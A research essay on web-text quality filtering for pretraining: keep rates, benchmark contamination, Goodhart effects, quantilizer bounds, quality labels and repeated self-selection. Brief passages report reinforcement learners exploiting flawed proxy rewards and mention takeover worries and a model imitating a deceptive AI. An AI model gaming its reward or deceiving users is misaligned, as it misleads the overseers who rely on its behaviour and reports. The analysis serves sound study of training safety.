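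From these crossing points, the researchers estimated how much compute a developer would need before training on the full 240 trillion tokens beat training on the RefinedWeb selection. One estimate assumes 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumes four passes over the pool, and both come to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

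The two estimates agree, but both extrapolate from the same measurements to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. They also compare raw text only with text filtered by rules that remove spam, repetition and foreign-language pages, so they don't show when raw text would overtake text chosen by a quality classifier such as DCLM's. The pool dates from before chatbots became common, so it contains little machine-written text, and the researchers say it is unclear whether more such text would do harm.

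### Scarce compute and scarce text

Gao found that moderate filtering helped, and Mohri and colleagues found that no filtering was best. Their results are compatible because Gao fixed the amount of text after filtering, and Mohri and colleagues fixed the amount before it. Gao's strictest filter only required searching through more raw pages, and every model still trained on 40 gigabytes. When compute is the bottleneck, a model can train on only a small part of the web, so it makes sense to skip the spam. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the same strictness removed most of the training data. A model that has already trained on the good pages many times gains more from a new mediocre page than from repeating the good ones.

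The harm from overly strict filtering therefore has two possible sources, a shortage of text and the selected text itself. Gao's models weren't short of text, so something about the selected text must have lowered their scores. In the other experiment, a shortage alone might explain why the strictest filters did worse.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, examined the range between these two cases. They compared RefinedWeb text with DCLM's filtered text, the top 10 percent of it as ranked by DCLM's classifier. At several compute budgets, ten passes over the smaller set gave better test scores than one pass over the larger one. This required increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorizing.

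Repeating text still hurt performance. A 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens scored 0.550 on a normalized average of 22 tasks when no text was repeated. It scored 0.489 when trained on ten passes over a tenth of the text, and doubling the weight decay raised that to 0.523. Fang and colleagues warn that when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the strict selection many times will probably do worse than repeating the looser one a couple of times. Mohri and colleagues worked under those conditions, and their results support the warning.

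The best keep rate may rise with compute even when nobody has to repeat any text. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a web dataset, ranked by a filter of their own. The strictest setting was best for small training runs, and looser settings overtook it in turn. They summarize the trend as

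F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of operations used in training. The formula gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ operations and 22 percent at 10²³.

If the fitted trend continued, the best keep rate would reach 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ training operations, fewer than the largest runs already use. But Mizrahi and colleagues fitted their scaling curves to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, and they say that another kind of curve may fit better as the rate approaches 100 percent. When they kept a model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best keep rate rose much more slowly. The direction of the trend agrees with Mohri and colleagues' work, but neither study shows at what scale a developer should stop filtering.

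### Test questions in the web text

A filter can also raise scores by keeping pages that contain benchmark questions. These questions appear on the web for several reasons, according to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching huge text collections. Some benchmarks take their questions from public websites, as SWE-bench does with software problems. Other quizzes and benchmarks reuse questions from GSM8K, and papers and blogs quote a question from GPQA, a hard science test, as an example. Most of the contaminated entries found with the tool had both the question and its answer in the text.

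Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, tested how quality classifiers rank such pages. They wrote each of 35 test questions (15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA) as a separate document with its answer choices and solution. They mixed these with 99,965 ordinary pages from FineWeb and had four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents.

DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier gave the questions no noticeable advantage. The fourth classifier, which the developers of the first OLMo models had used, selects for textbook-like text. The classifiers known for producing better models also tended to rank the questions higher.

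The classifiers' training examples probably explain the differences. A test question with a worked solution looks much like the answers and explanations that DCLM's classifier was trained to recognize, and like the school material that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores highly. The Inria team had a judge model rate pages for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness, with no special credit for teaching or answering questions.

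If a filter keeps a fraction k of the text, including a page with a leaked question, that page's share of the training text grows by a factor of 1/k. Keeping the top 5 percent multiplies the share by 20. If the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens, the model trains on the leaked question 20 times as often on average. The filter adds no copies of the question, so this happens only if someone has already posted it.

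Godey and colleagues think quality filtering may have put more benchmark questions into the OLMo models' training data. They found 24 percent of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes text selected by DCLM's classifier, and 1 percent in that of its predecessor. The two datasets differ in other ways, and some matches don't show that the test itself was in the data, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter model was 6.2 points more accurate on the matched questions than on the rest, but Godey and colleagues' own eight-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, showed the same gap. Either the matched questions are easier, or they are so common online that most models have seen them.

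Contamination can be much heavier in more recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests in which four public pretrained models answered a benchmark question and then kept writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, with their answers, including 96 percent of the programming test HumanEval and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a science test. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE reproduced questions in the order of the test file, so it had probably been trained on the file itself. A quality filter that happened to favor a few quiz pages is unlikely to explain leakage on that scale.

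### Selecting text for the tests

Mizrahi and colleagues deliberately built their filter to raise benchmark scores. They used a neural network to turn 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 benchmark questions into lists of numbers. They then ranked the documents by similarity to each question and scored each document by its best rank. Finally, they trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top tenth and used it to select 10 percent of a much larger pool.

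Selecting training text for one benchmark at a time worked, but only narrowly. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on text selected for HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes, scored 61.5 on that test and 28.7 on MMLU. A model of the same size trained on text selected for MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag.

They also compared a filter aimed at ten standard tests together, a filter aimed at 39 other tests, and DCLM's classifier. These models were the same size but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

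| Filter | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter that did best on the ten standard tests came third on the other tests. Mizrahi and colleagues call this Goodhart's law, because the ten tests stopped being a good guide to general ability once the researchers selected text to raise scores on them. Leaked questions don't explain the advantage. Selecting with the tests' practice questions gave almost the same result as selecting with the real ones (62.3 and 62.4), and removing pages that overlapped with the tests lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

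Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, got a similar effect from vocabulary alone. Their filter compares word frequencies in a set of benchmarks with those in the training text, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch, and drops the documents that increase the mismatch most. They applied it to DCLM's data at several keep rates and trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. Accuracy on the seven targeted benchmarks rose every time they tightened the filter, by about 14 points for each bit of reduced mismatch. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

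Kim and colleagues also checked for leaks by deleting every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, then selecting again and retraining. The filter's advantage over random selection shrank from 4.13 to 3.40 points, so verbatim leaks explain less than a fifth of it. Neither they nor Mizrahi and colleagues could rule out paraphrased questions, which this matching misses. But on this evidence, the filter gains far more from choosing text that suits the benchmarks than from choosing text that contains their questions.

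### What a higher score shows

Developers often choose filters by their effect on benchmark scores. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the DCLM team tried out candidate positive examples against standard benchmarks, much as Penedo and colleagues did with cut-offs for FineWeb-Edu. A higher score on those benchmarks is then partly a result of how the developers chose the filter.

Some of the rise may be luck. If a team tries ten equally good filters, and the scores of identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.8 points above that filter's true level. This is regressional Goodhart again, but from selecting filters instead of pages. A fresh training run with the chosen filter would give a score without this bias, if the team can afford one.

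Another part of the gain is real improvement that doesn't extend beyond the tests. The experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues allows a rough estimate of its size. On the ten standard tests, their model trained on unfiltered text scored 63.3. Training on text selected for those tests raised the score by 3.2 points, and training on text selected for the 39 other tests raised it by 1.7. On a second pool of text, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points. So between half and two thirds of the improvement remained when the ten tests weren't used to select the text. The remaining improvement varied by test. On the first pool, selecting for the 39 other tests raised MMLU by 8.5 points and lowered HellaSwag by 2.2.

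DCLM's strong result on the 39 tests is less reassuring than it looks, because Mizrahi and colleagues took those tests from DCLM's own evaluation suite. The filter aimed at the ten standard tests did worst on the other 39, and it was the only one of the three filters in the table that had no connection with them.

A filter that nobody tuned to benchmarks is hard to judge. Godey and colleagues designed one to select good writing in general, and their models did poorly on standard benchmarks, especially HellaSwag and MMLU. A judge model comparing passages from various models tended to choose theirs, so perhaps the benchmarks don't measure what the filter improved. But the filter was also based on a judge model's ratings, so the judge and the filter may favor the same kinds of text. The researchers also list untested choices in their training software that could have lowered the benchmark scores.

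Loss on ordinary text is a useful second measure because a model can't improve it by matching the format of a quiz. Nait Saada and colleagues found that loss on the trusted texts could get worse while test scores improved. If a developer reports only the scores, readers can't tell whether the model has become better at predicting what people write or only at the kind of text the tests reward.

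## Whether training on filtered text is a form of optimization

A developer who tightens a filter shifts the training text toward whatever raises the score. Whether this counts as optimization depends partly on how far a filter can shift the text, and the keep rate k sets an easily calculated limit on that shift.

### How far a cut-off can move the text

Let p(x) be the probability of page x in the pool and s(x) its quality score. A filter with cut-off τ drops every page that scores below τ and leaves the others in their old proportions. The probabilities of the remaining pages add up to k, so dividing by k makes them add up to 1 again:

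p_k(x) = p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ τ] / k.

The bracketed term equals 1 for a page that passes and 0 for one that fails, so each page either becomes 1/k times as common as before or disappears. A kind of page, such as recipes, can therefore become at most 1/k times as common, and it reaches that limit only if every page of that kind passes.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. For every page that remains, the ratio p_k(x)/p(x) is 1/k, so

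KL(p_k‖p) = Σ p_k(x) log₂ (p_k(x)/p(x)) = log₂ (1/k).

This is the filter's selection pressure in bits. Each halving of the pool adds one bit.

| Selection | Keep rate | Most that any kind of page can grow | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a pool | 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| FineWeb-Edu, from FineWeb | 8.7% | 11.5 times | 3.5 |
| DCLM's full pipeline, from raw web text | 2.1% | 48 times | 5.6 |
| GPT-3's version of Common Crawl | 1.3% | 77 times | 6.3 |

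Other cleaning steps account for part of the reduction for both GPT-3 and DCLM, so the quality classifiers alone applied less selection pressure than the table suggests. The DCLM figure comes from Mohri and colleagues.

GPT-3's rule kept pages partly at random, but the cap still applies. If page x has a chance a(x) of being kept, and k is the average of these chances over the pool, then p_k(x) = p(x)·a(x)/k. Since a(x) is at most 1, no page's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/k. At a given keep rate, randomness only lowers the number of bits. In the earlier example, where 99 percent of pages scored 0 and the rest scored 1, GPT-3's rule keeps 1.2 percent of the pool and applies 4.9 bits of pressure, while a sharp cut-off with the same keep rate would apply 6.4.

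These divergences are small compared with that of an unlimited optimizer. A program that always wrote the highest-scoring page would put all its probability on one text x, and its divergence from the pool would be −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in the pool. Penedo and colleagues' model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 14.5 on Common Crawl text, or 3.9 bits per token. At that rate, the divergence for a 500-token page would be about 1,900 bits, compared with at most 6.3 bits for GPT-3's filter.

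### Web text as the base of a quantilizer

The formula for p_k also describes a proposal for limiting AI agents. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility may exploit any gap between its utility function and what its designers want. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal.

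Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies a version even closer to text filtering. It ranks human demonstrations by a proxy reward and trains a system to imitate only the top fraction q. Quality filtering does the same with pages as the demonstrations, the quality score as the reward and k as q. A model that matched its filtered training text perfectly would be a quantilizer with the web as its base distribution. It would imitate the whole pool at k = 1 and write only the highest-scoring pages as k approached zero.

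Taylor's main result is a bound on harm. Suppose that each page x has a cost c(x), which is never negative and which the score ignores. Since p_k(x) is never more than p(x)/k,

Σ p_k(x) c(x) ≤ (1/k) Σ p(x) c(x).

The average cost under a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent is at most 10 times the average cost under the base distribution, and for the top 1 percent it is at most 100 times. If one page in 100,000 gives dangerous medical advice before GPT-3's filtering, at most about one in 1,300 does afterward.

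Carey turns this into a guarantee about quality. Suppose a score never understates a page's quality but overstates it by h points on average across the pool. If a fraction k of the pages is kept, their average true quality is at least their average score minus h/k. If h is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5 and 9 percent of pages are kept, their average true quality is at most 1.1 points below their average score. If 1.3 percent are kept, the bound on this gap is 7.7 points, which is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee is uninformative.

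The guarantee assumes that the score never understates quality. If the score can understate a page's quality by up to c points, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − k)/k, which is 10 points when c = 1 and the keep rate k is 9 percent. Carey also shows that if the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitating the whole base distribution keeps any guarantee. Web filters err in both directions, accepting some junk and rejecting some good pages.

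### Ten thousand pages

A made-up example shows both errors. A filter keeps 200 of 10,000 pages, or 2 percent. It can therefore make any kind of page at most 50 times as common as it was in the pool, and its selection pressure is 5.6 bits.

| Kind of page | In the pool | Kept | Share of pool | Share of filtered text | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pages | 100 | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 times |
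| Informed forum posts | 900 | 45 | 9% | 22.5% | 2.5 times |
| Spam in textbook style | 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 25% | 50 times |
| Everything else | 8,950 | 5 | 89.5% | 2.5% | 0.03 times |

The useful pages, which are reference pages and forum posts, rise from 10 percent of the text to 72.5 percent. A developer who measured only those pages would miss that spam in textbook style also rises, from 0.5 percent to 25 percent, because the classifier cannot tell it from real textbook writing. This 50-fold increase is the largest possible with this filter, so if each spam page counts as one unit of harm, the average harm is exactly at Taylor's limit. A looser filter that kept 1,000 pages, including all the spam, would have held spam to 5 percent.

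The filter also removes 855 of the 900 forum posts. Their share of the text still more than doubles, so a developer who looked only at the mix would not notice the loss. Forum posts made up nine tenths of the useful pages in the pool but less than a third of those that remain. If they contain knowledge that the reference pages lack, such as how to fix a particular model of boiler, the filter has removed most of it. Taylor's bound does not prevent this, because it limits only how much a kind of page can grow as a share of the text, and a filter can remove any kind of page entirely.

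### Imitating a subset or optimizing a score

A model trained on the 200 pages can be described as only imitating them. The training program never receives the scores, so training doesn't reward the model for finding text that would score even higher. Suppose the filter's classifier averages over single words, as some fastText filters do. A page that repeated the classifier's highest-scoring word 500 times would score at least as high as any real page. A system trained to raise the score could end up writing such pages, but a good imitator would not, because people don't write them.

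The opposing description is that selection is itself optimization, which the developer does before training begins. This is true in an exact sense, because among all the distributions in which no page is more than 1/k times as common as in the pool, p_k has the highest average score. Any other would have to move probability from pages above the cut-off to pages below it. The developer has therefore maximized the score within a limit on how far the distribution may stray from the pool, and the model learns the result, including its errors. A quarter of what the model writes will be spam in textbook style, although it has no aim of producing spam.

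Mathematically, training on filtered text can be described equally well as plain imitation of a subset or as reward-weighted training on the whole pool, because the updates to the model are the same. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) writes filtering as an objective on the whole pool, in which the usual log-likelihood is multiplied by 1 for documents that score above a threshold and by 0 for the rest. It lists this objective beside reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement-learning method that instead multiplies the log-likelihood of each passage by exp(R/β), where R is the passage's reward and β is a constant.

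The dispute is about which danger matters. For Cohen and Hutter, who worry about a takeover, imitation is the relevant description, because no page records a takeover and making the selected pages 77 times as common does not add one. A developer who worries that a model will absorb a classifier's mistakes should describe the training as optimization.

Carey's experiments with simple games show the difference between selecting by a flawed proxy and optimizing it. In one, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to hop forward and stay upright, but the proxy reward measures only how far it leans forward. A reinforcement learner trained on the proxy leaned forward and fell over. A system trained to imitate the 1 percent of human-controlled attempts that leaned forward the most did much better than one trained to imitate all of them, presumably because people who hop well also lean.

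In the other two games, a car between two hills and video pinball, the reinforcement learners also exploited the proxy. Systems that imitated only high-scoring attempts beat them, but did somewhat worse than systems that imitated every attempt. Selecting by a flawed proxy was therefore safer than optimizing it in all three games, and better than plain imitation in one. The theoretical guarantee covered only pinball, where selection did worse than plain imitation, so it was a poor guide to where selection would help.

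In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn doubts that quantilizers gain much over the generative models they are built on. To quantilize with a model, a developer can draw 1/q samples and keep the best. The results are more capable only to the extent that they are unlikely under the base distribution, and Jermyn argues that they are more dangerous to the same extent. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to generate many answers for each one kept. A reply to the post suggests avoiding this by training a second model on filtered data. Quality filtering does much the same with existing pages, which have to be scored only once.

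### Where the bound stops holding

The bound applies to the filtered text, and a trained model matches that text only approximately. Suppose a model reproduces the filtered distribution in 99 percent of its output. Its loss exceeds the best possible by at most log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits per page, which would be very hard to notice. But the other 1 percent could be anything, including text that never occurs in the pool, and nothing limits the harm it could do. Carey makes the same point about the systems in the games, which learned from a sample of attempts and only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

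The cap also concerns whole pages, whereas people use a model by giving it the start of a text. Let a(c) be the fraction of pages beginning with the words c that pass the filter. The filtered distribution of continuations y is then

p_k(y | c) = p(y | c) / a(c)

if the whole page passes, and zero otherwise. A continuation can become 1/a(c) times as common, which may be far more than 1/k. In the 10,000-page pool, all the reference pages pass, so a typical reference-page opening leads to the same continuations as before. Only one forum post in 20 passes, so a continuation there can become 20 times as common. For the remaining pages, 5 out of 8,950 pass, and the limit is 1,790 times. The filter can therefore distort a model's answers most for people who write the way the discarded pages do. A real model would soften this by generalizing from similar texts, but nothing in the bound says which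 way it will generalize.

Prompts can add selection. Jermyn's example is a prompt that asks for the work of a good and extremely capable person. If such a prompt limits the model to the best 1 percent of a corpus that had already passed a 1.3 percent filter, the cap rises to about 7,700 times and the pressure to 12.9 bits. Jermyn worries that text this unlikely may no longer come from people in any meaningful sense. A model asked for the insights of a biologist better than any alive could be imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be one. Developers who filter text again after a model has rewritten it, or who later train the model by reward, also go beyond what a single cut-off can do.

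Finally, the bound is reassuring only to the extent that the pool is safe. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people already trust. Carey's reasoning in *when to use quantilization* is that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward but should not often commit them in the demonstrations. Nobody wrote the web as a demonstration of good behavior, and a harm that is common in the pool can remain common, or become more common, in the filtered text. A commenter on Jermyn's post considers this a bigger problem than the loss of safety from selection itself.

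### Plain imitation, filtering and labels

Korbak and colleagues compared the effects of filtering on a model with those of other ways of using a score. They trained models of 124 million parameters, small even for 2023, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three scores they used were a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic, the number of pieces of personal information such as email addresses, and the number of violations of PEP8, a Python style guide.

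The researchers trained one set of models on all the text, as in ordinary pretraining, and another only on documents whose average score passed a threshold. They trained a third set on all the text, but put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code, according to its score. To generate text from these models, they began with the "good" marker. They call this third method conditional training.

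Labels and filters aim at the same distribution. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(x | good) = p(x) · 1[x is labeled good] / P(good),

which is the formula for a cut-off, with P(good), the share of text labeled good, in place of k. The difference is that a model trained with labels has also learned from the rest of the text, and a developer can stop asking for the good part.

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training text. This measures how far training moved the models' output toward what the score favors, which is the question here, but not whether people would find the text less offensive. They measured capability partly by divergence from GPT-3, a measure they admit favors models trained the way GPT-3 was.

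| Training method | Movement toward the score | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | None; average toxicity of 0.0141 | None, as the baseline |
| Filtering | Best on code style, second best on the other two | The largest of any method on personal information and code style |
| "Good" and "bad" labels | Best on toxicity (0.0011) and personal information | Small; slightly better than plain imitation on a reading test, worse on HumanEval |

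Both methods changed the output substantially, and labels made it about 13 times less toxic by the classifier's measure. Filtering reduced capability more than labels did on two of the three tasks. However, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw less distinct text and repeated it more often. Some of the lost capability therefore comes from a shortage of text, as in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, and a developer with a much larger pool might avoid that part of the loss. On HumanEval, filtering was also the only method that matched plain imitation when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

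The toxicity result also shows a gap between a distribution and a model trained on it. Sentences got the "good" marker only if their toxicity was at most 0.00056, but the samples the model wrote after that marker averaged 0.0011, about twice the limit. The comparison is rough because the classifier scored single sentences in training and whole samples in the test. Still, a model that imitated the good sentences perfectly should have stayed much closer to the limit.

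The labels worked best when the model had them from the start. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them for the second half, and 0.0023 when they did so for the last tenth. No method made a model safe against someone trying to provoke it. When another language model searched for prompts that brought out bad text, the scores for every method kept getting worse over ten rounds. Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should "move beyond imitation learning" in pretraining.

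### Labels in newer models

Later work has tried labels on larger models and for other purposes. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method called MeCo, which uses no quality score. MeCo puts each page's web address before its text, then leaves the addresses out at the end of training so that the model can work without them. Pretraining needed up to 33 percent less compute for the same results, and prompting the model with suitable addresses improved its performance further and reduced harmful output. So part of the benefit of labels may come from telling the model what kind of text it is reading, whether or not anyone has judged the text's quality.

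Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tests them on artificial languages generated by formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, because they had learned to rely on the label. They caught up when the prompts were longer.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, applied quality labels at a larger scale at NVIDIA. A judge model rated each document, and they put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of it for training. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labeling only the part that came from two collections of mathematics and code. The model averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without labels. Most of the gain was in mathematics and code.

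They also compared labeling with discarding. Starting from a partly trained model, they continued training on a mathematics corpus, using only the documents with the top label, the top two or the top three. The documents kept their labels in every version, so the comparison isolates the effect of discarding text. The broader selections did better at every level of compute, and the gap widened as compute grew. Beyond about 10²¹ operations, the model trained only on the top label got worse, probably because it was repeating the same small set of documents. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, labels beat strict filtering when text was scarce. The results don't show whether this would hold if a developer could replace the discarded documents with fresh ones of the same quality.

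The five labels also allow a direct test of prompting for higher quality. The table shows scores for a model trained on labeled mathematics and tested on the first two benchmarks, and for another trained on labeled code and tested on the last two. MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short Python exercises.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
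| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| No labels in training or prompt | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

The top label never gave the best result. In code it was worse than the three middle labels and barely better than training without labels. Only about 3.5 percent of the code corpus had the top label, so asking for it applies about 4.8 bits of selection. Cui and colleagues found that this small group leans toward formulaic code in a narrow style. On MBPP, the model prompted with "high" wrote programs averaging 1,474 characters, compared with 915 for "medium-low". It also more often tried to import libraries that weren't installed on the test machine. This looks like extremal Goodhart, in which the judge's ratings stop tracking whether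 code works at the top of the scale. A simpler explanation is that the model had too few top-rated examples to learn from, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Another of their models picked up its judge's taste in function names. On the original version of MBPP, the test calls a function by a fixed name, such as find_Volume. Prompted with "high", the model preferred descriptive names such as calculate_triangular_prism_volume, and 58 percent of its programs had the wrong name, against 4 percent without a label. Nearly all the misnamed programs failed, although many may have been correct otherwise. When the team supplied the name, the score with "high" rose to 59.4, above the 52.1 without a label but below the 61.5 with "low". Only the mathematics and code collections in this model's training data had labels, so any label may have helped by signaling that the text was curated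 code, much as a web address does in MeCo.

### When deletion is the aim

Scoring text for danger instead of quality raises the same question but changes the comparison. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. After safety training and then further, harmless training on school mathematics, a model pretrained on everything complied with harmful requests 38.8 percent of the time. A model pretrained only on pages rated 0 complied 43.8 percent of the time, and the researchers suspect that it had never learned to recognize harmful material.

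Adding rewritten versions of the harmful pages, examples of refusals, and moral lessons lowered the figure to 20.0 percent. In the full method, the researchers also scattered a warning marker through the harmful text during pretraining. When the model writes an answer, the program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half after which the marker is most probable. This reduced compliance to about 8 percent. Introducing the markers only during instruction tuning left compliance at about 30 percent. The 1/k cap doesn't apply to this selection because it happens at every step of the answer instead of once per page.

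Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reached a different result because they aimed to remove an ability from the model rather than make it behave well. They removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing medical tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, leaving it comparable to an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and still learned to refuse medical questions.

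Labeling the medical text would not do this, since the model would still learn the text and a user might find a way to ask for it. The damage to the removed subject grew with model size, so developers who use quality filters can't count on larger models to recover what the filters take out. A quality filter usually removes only part of a subject, so its effects should be milder, but the filter applied to the 10,000-page pool removed 95 percent of the forum posts.

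Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a theoretical reason to prefer labeling pages over filtering them when nobody wants to delete an ability. The paper studies programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome for people who then act on the prediction. Building one user's preferences into the training loss can make the program learn less about the world, and later adjustments can't recover what it didn't learn. Under certain conditions, it is therefore better to train without preferences and apply them afterward. Filtering builds preferences into training by giving rejected pages no weight, while labels leave the choice until later. The analogy is loose because Gans's main model has one outcome and a language model predicts a whole vocabulary.

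Gans adds that the advantage can reverse when people find it too hard to apply their preferences well. Labels have this problem, because the best one in Cui and colleagues' experiments depended on the benchmark, and the team found it by trying all five on the tests themselves. An ordinary user would probably ask for "high" and, in code, get worse answers than with a mid-range label.

Some developers keep more of the pool without using labels. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards only clear noise and then samples the remaining documents according to a score for how much they contribute, an approach it calls "ranking rather than filtering". A page's chance of being sampled then rises by at most a factor of its sampling weight divided by the average weight over the pool. In the 10,000-page example, such a rule could still favor the reference pages while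 leaving most of the forum posts some chance of being sampled.

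## When the filter also shapes new text

Running a filter a second time with the same cut-off removes nothing, because every remaining page has already passed it. A developer who wants to select more strictly has to raise the cut-off, and each rise leaves less text to train on. Keeping the top tenth three times in a row would reduce FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 15 billion. A filter also can't create new pages. These limits no longer apply when a model writes new text and the filter scores that text too.

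### Selecting from a model's own output

Suppose a developer trains a model on the best fraction k of a pool, has it write a new pool, keeps the best fraction k of that, and trains the next model on the result. Assume that every model imitates its training text exactly. The first model then writes only texts from the top k of the original distribution. Filtering its output leaves only texts from the top k² of that distribution, and after t rounds the model writes only from the top k^t. A kind of text can become up to 1/k^t times as common as it was in the original pool, compared with at most 1/k times after one round. The table uses k = 10%.

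| Rounds | Part of the original distribution that remains | Most that any kind of text can grow | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 10% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 2 | Top 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 3 | Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10.0 |
| 6 | Top millionth | 1 million times | 19.9 |

A single filter that kept 0.1 percent of the pool would give the same distribution as three rounds, but it would leave little text. A model can write as much text as the developer wants, so a shortage of text no longer discourages very strict filtering.

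The assumption of exact imitation matters more here than with a single filter. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the first model's texts is of a kind that nobody has put on the web, such as a string of words the classifier scores highly, and that this kind gets the highest scores. It makes up one in 1,000 of the texts that pass the first selection and one in 100 after the second. After four selections nothing else is left, even if all the later models imitate perfectly. The cap limits growth relative to what the first model wrote, so it does not protect against that model's own mistakes.

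### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a gentler version of this loop. Their example is an image generator that shows a user four pictures and adds the user's choice to a dataset for training later models. In their model, the generator draws K samples from its current distribution p_t. The user picks each sample with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the user's reward for it. The next generator trains only on the picks. For very large K, the update is

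p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current output. For smaller K, no output can become more than K times as common in one round, the same cap as for a filter with a keep rate of 1/K.

They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward the original generator can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as some outputs have a higher reward than others. In the long run it reaches its maximum, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a reward 1 point above the rest. With large K, each round multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so it makes up about half of the output after seven rounds and 99.9 percent after 14.

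If the original generator gives some probability to outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. A filter with its cut-off at the highest possible score would produce the same distribution. The remaining outputs can still differ in ways the reward ignores, but few outputs tie for the top score when the score is finely graded.

Each generator in the loop only imitates selected output from the one before and never receives the reward, but the loop as a whole optimizes that reward. With large K, t rounds give the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to raise a reward while a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. The equivalent penalty has weight 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

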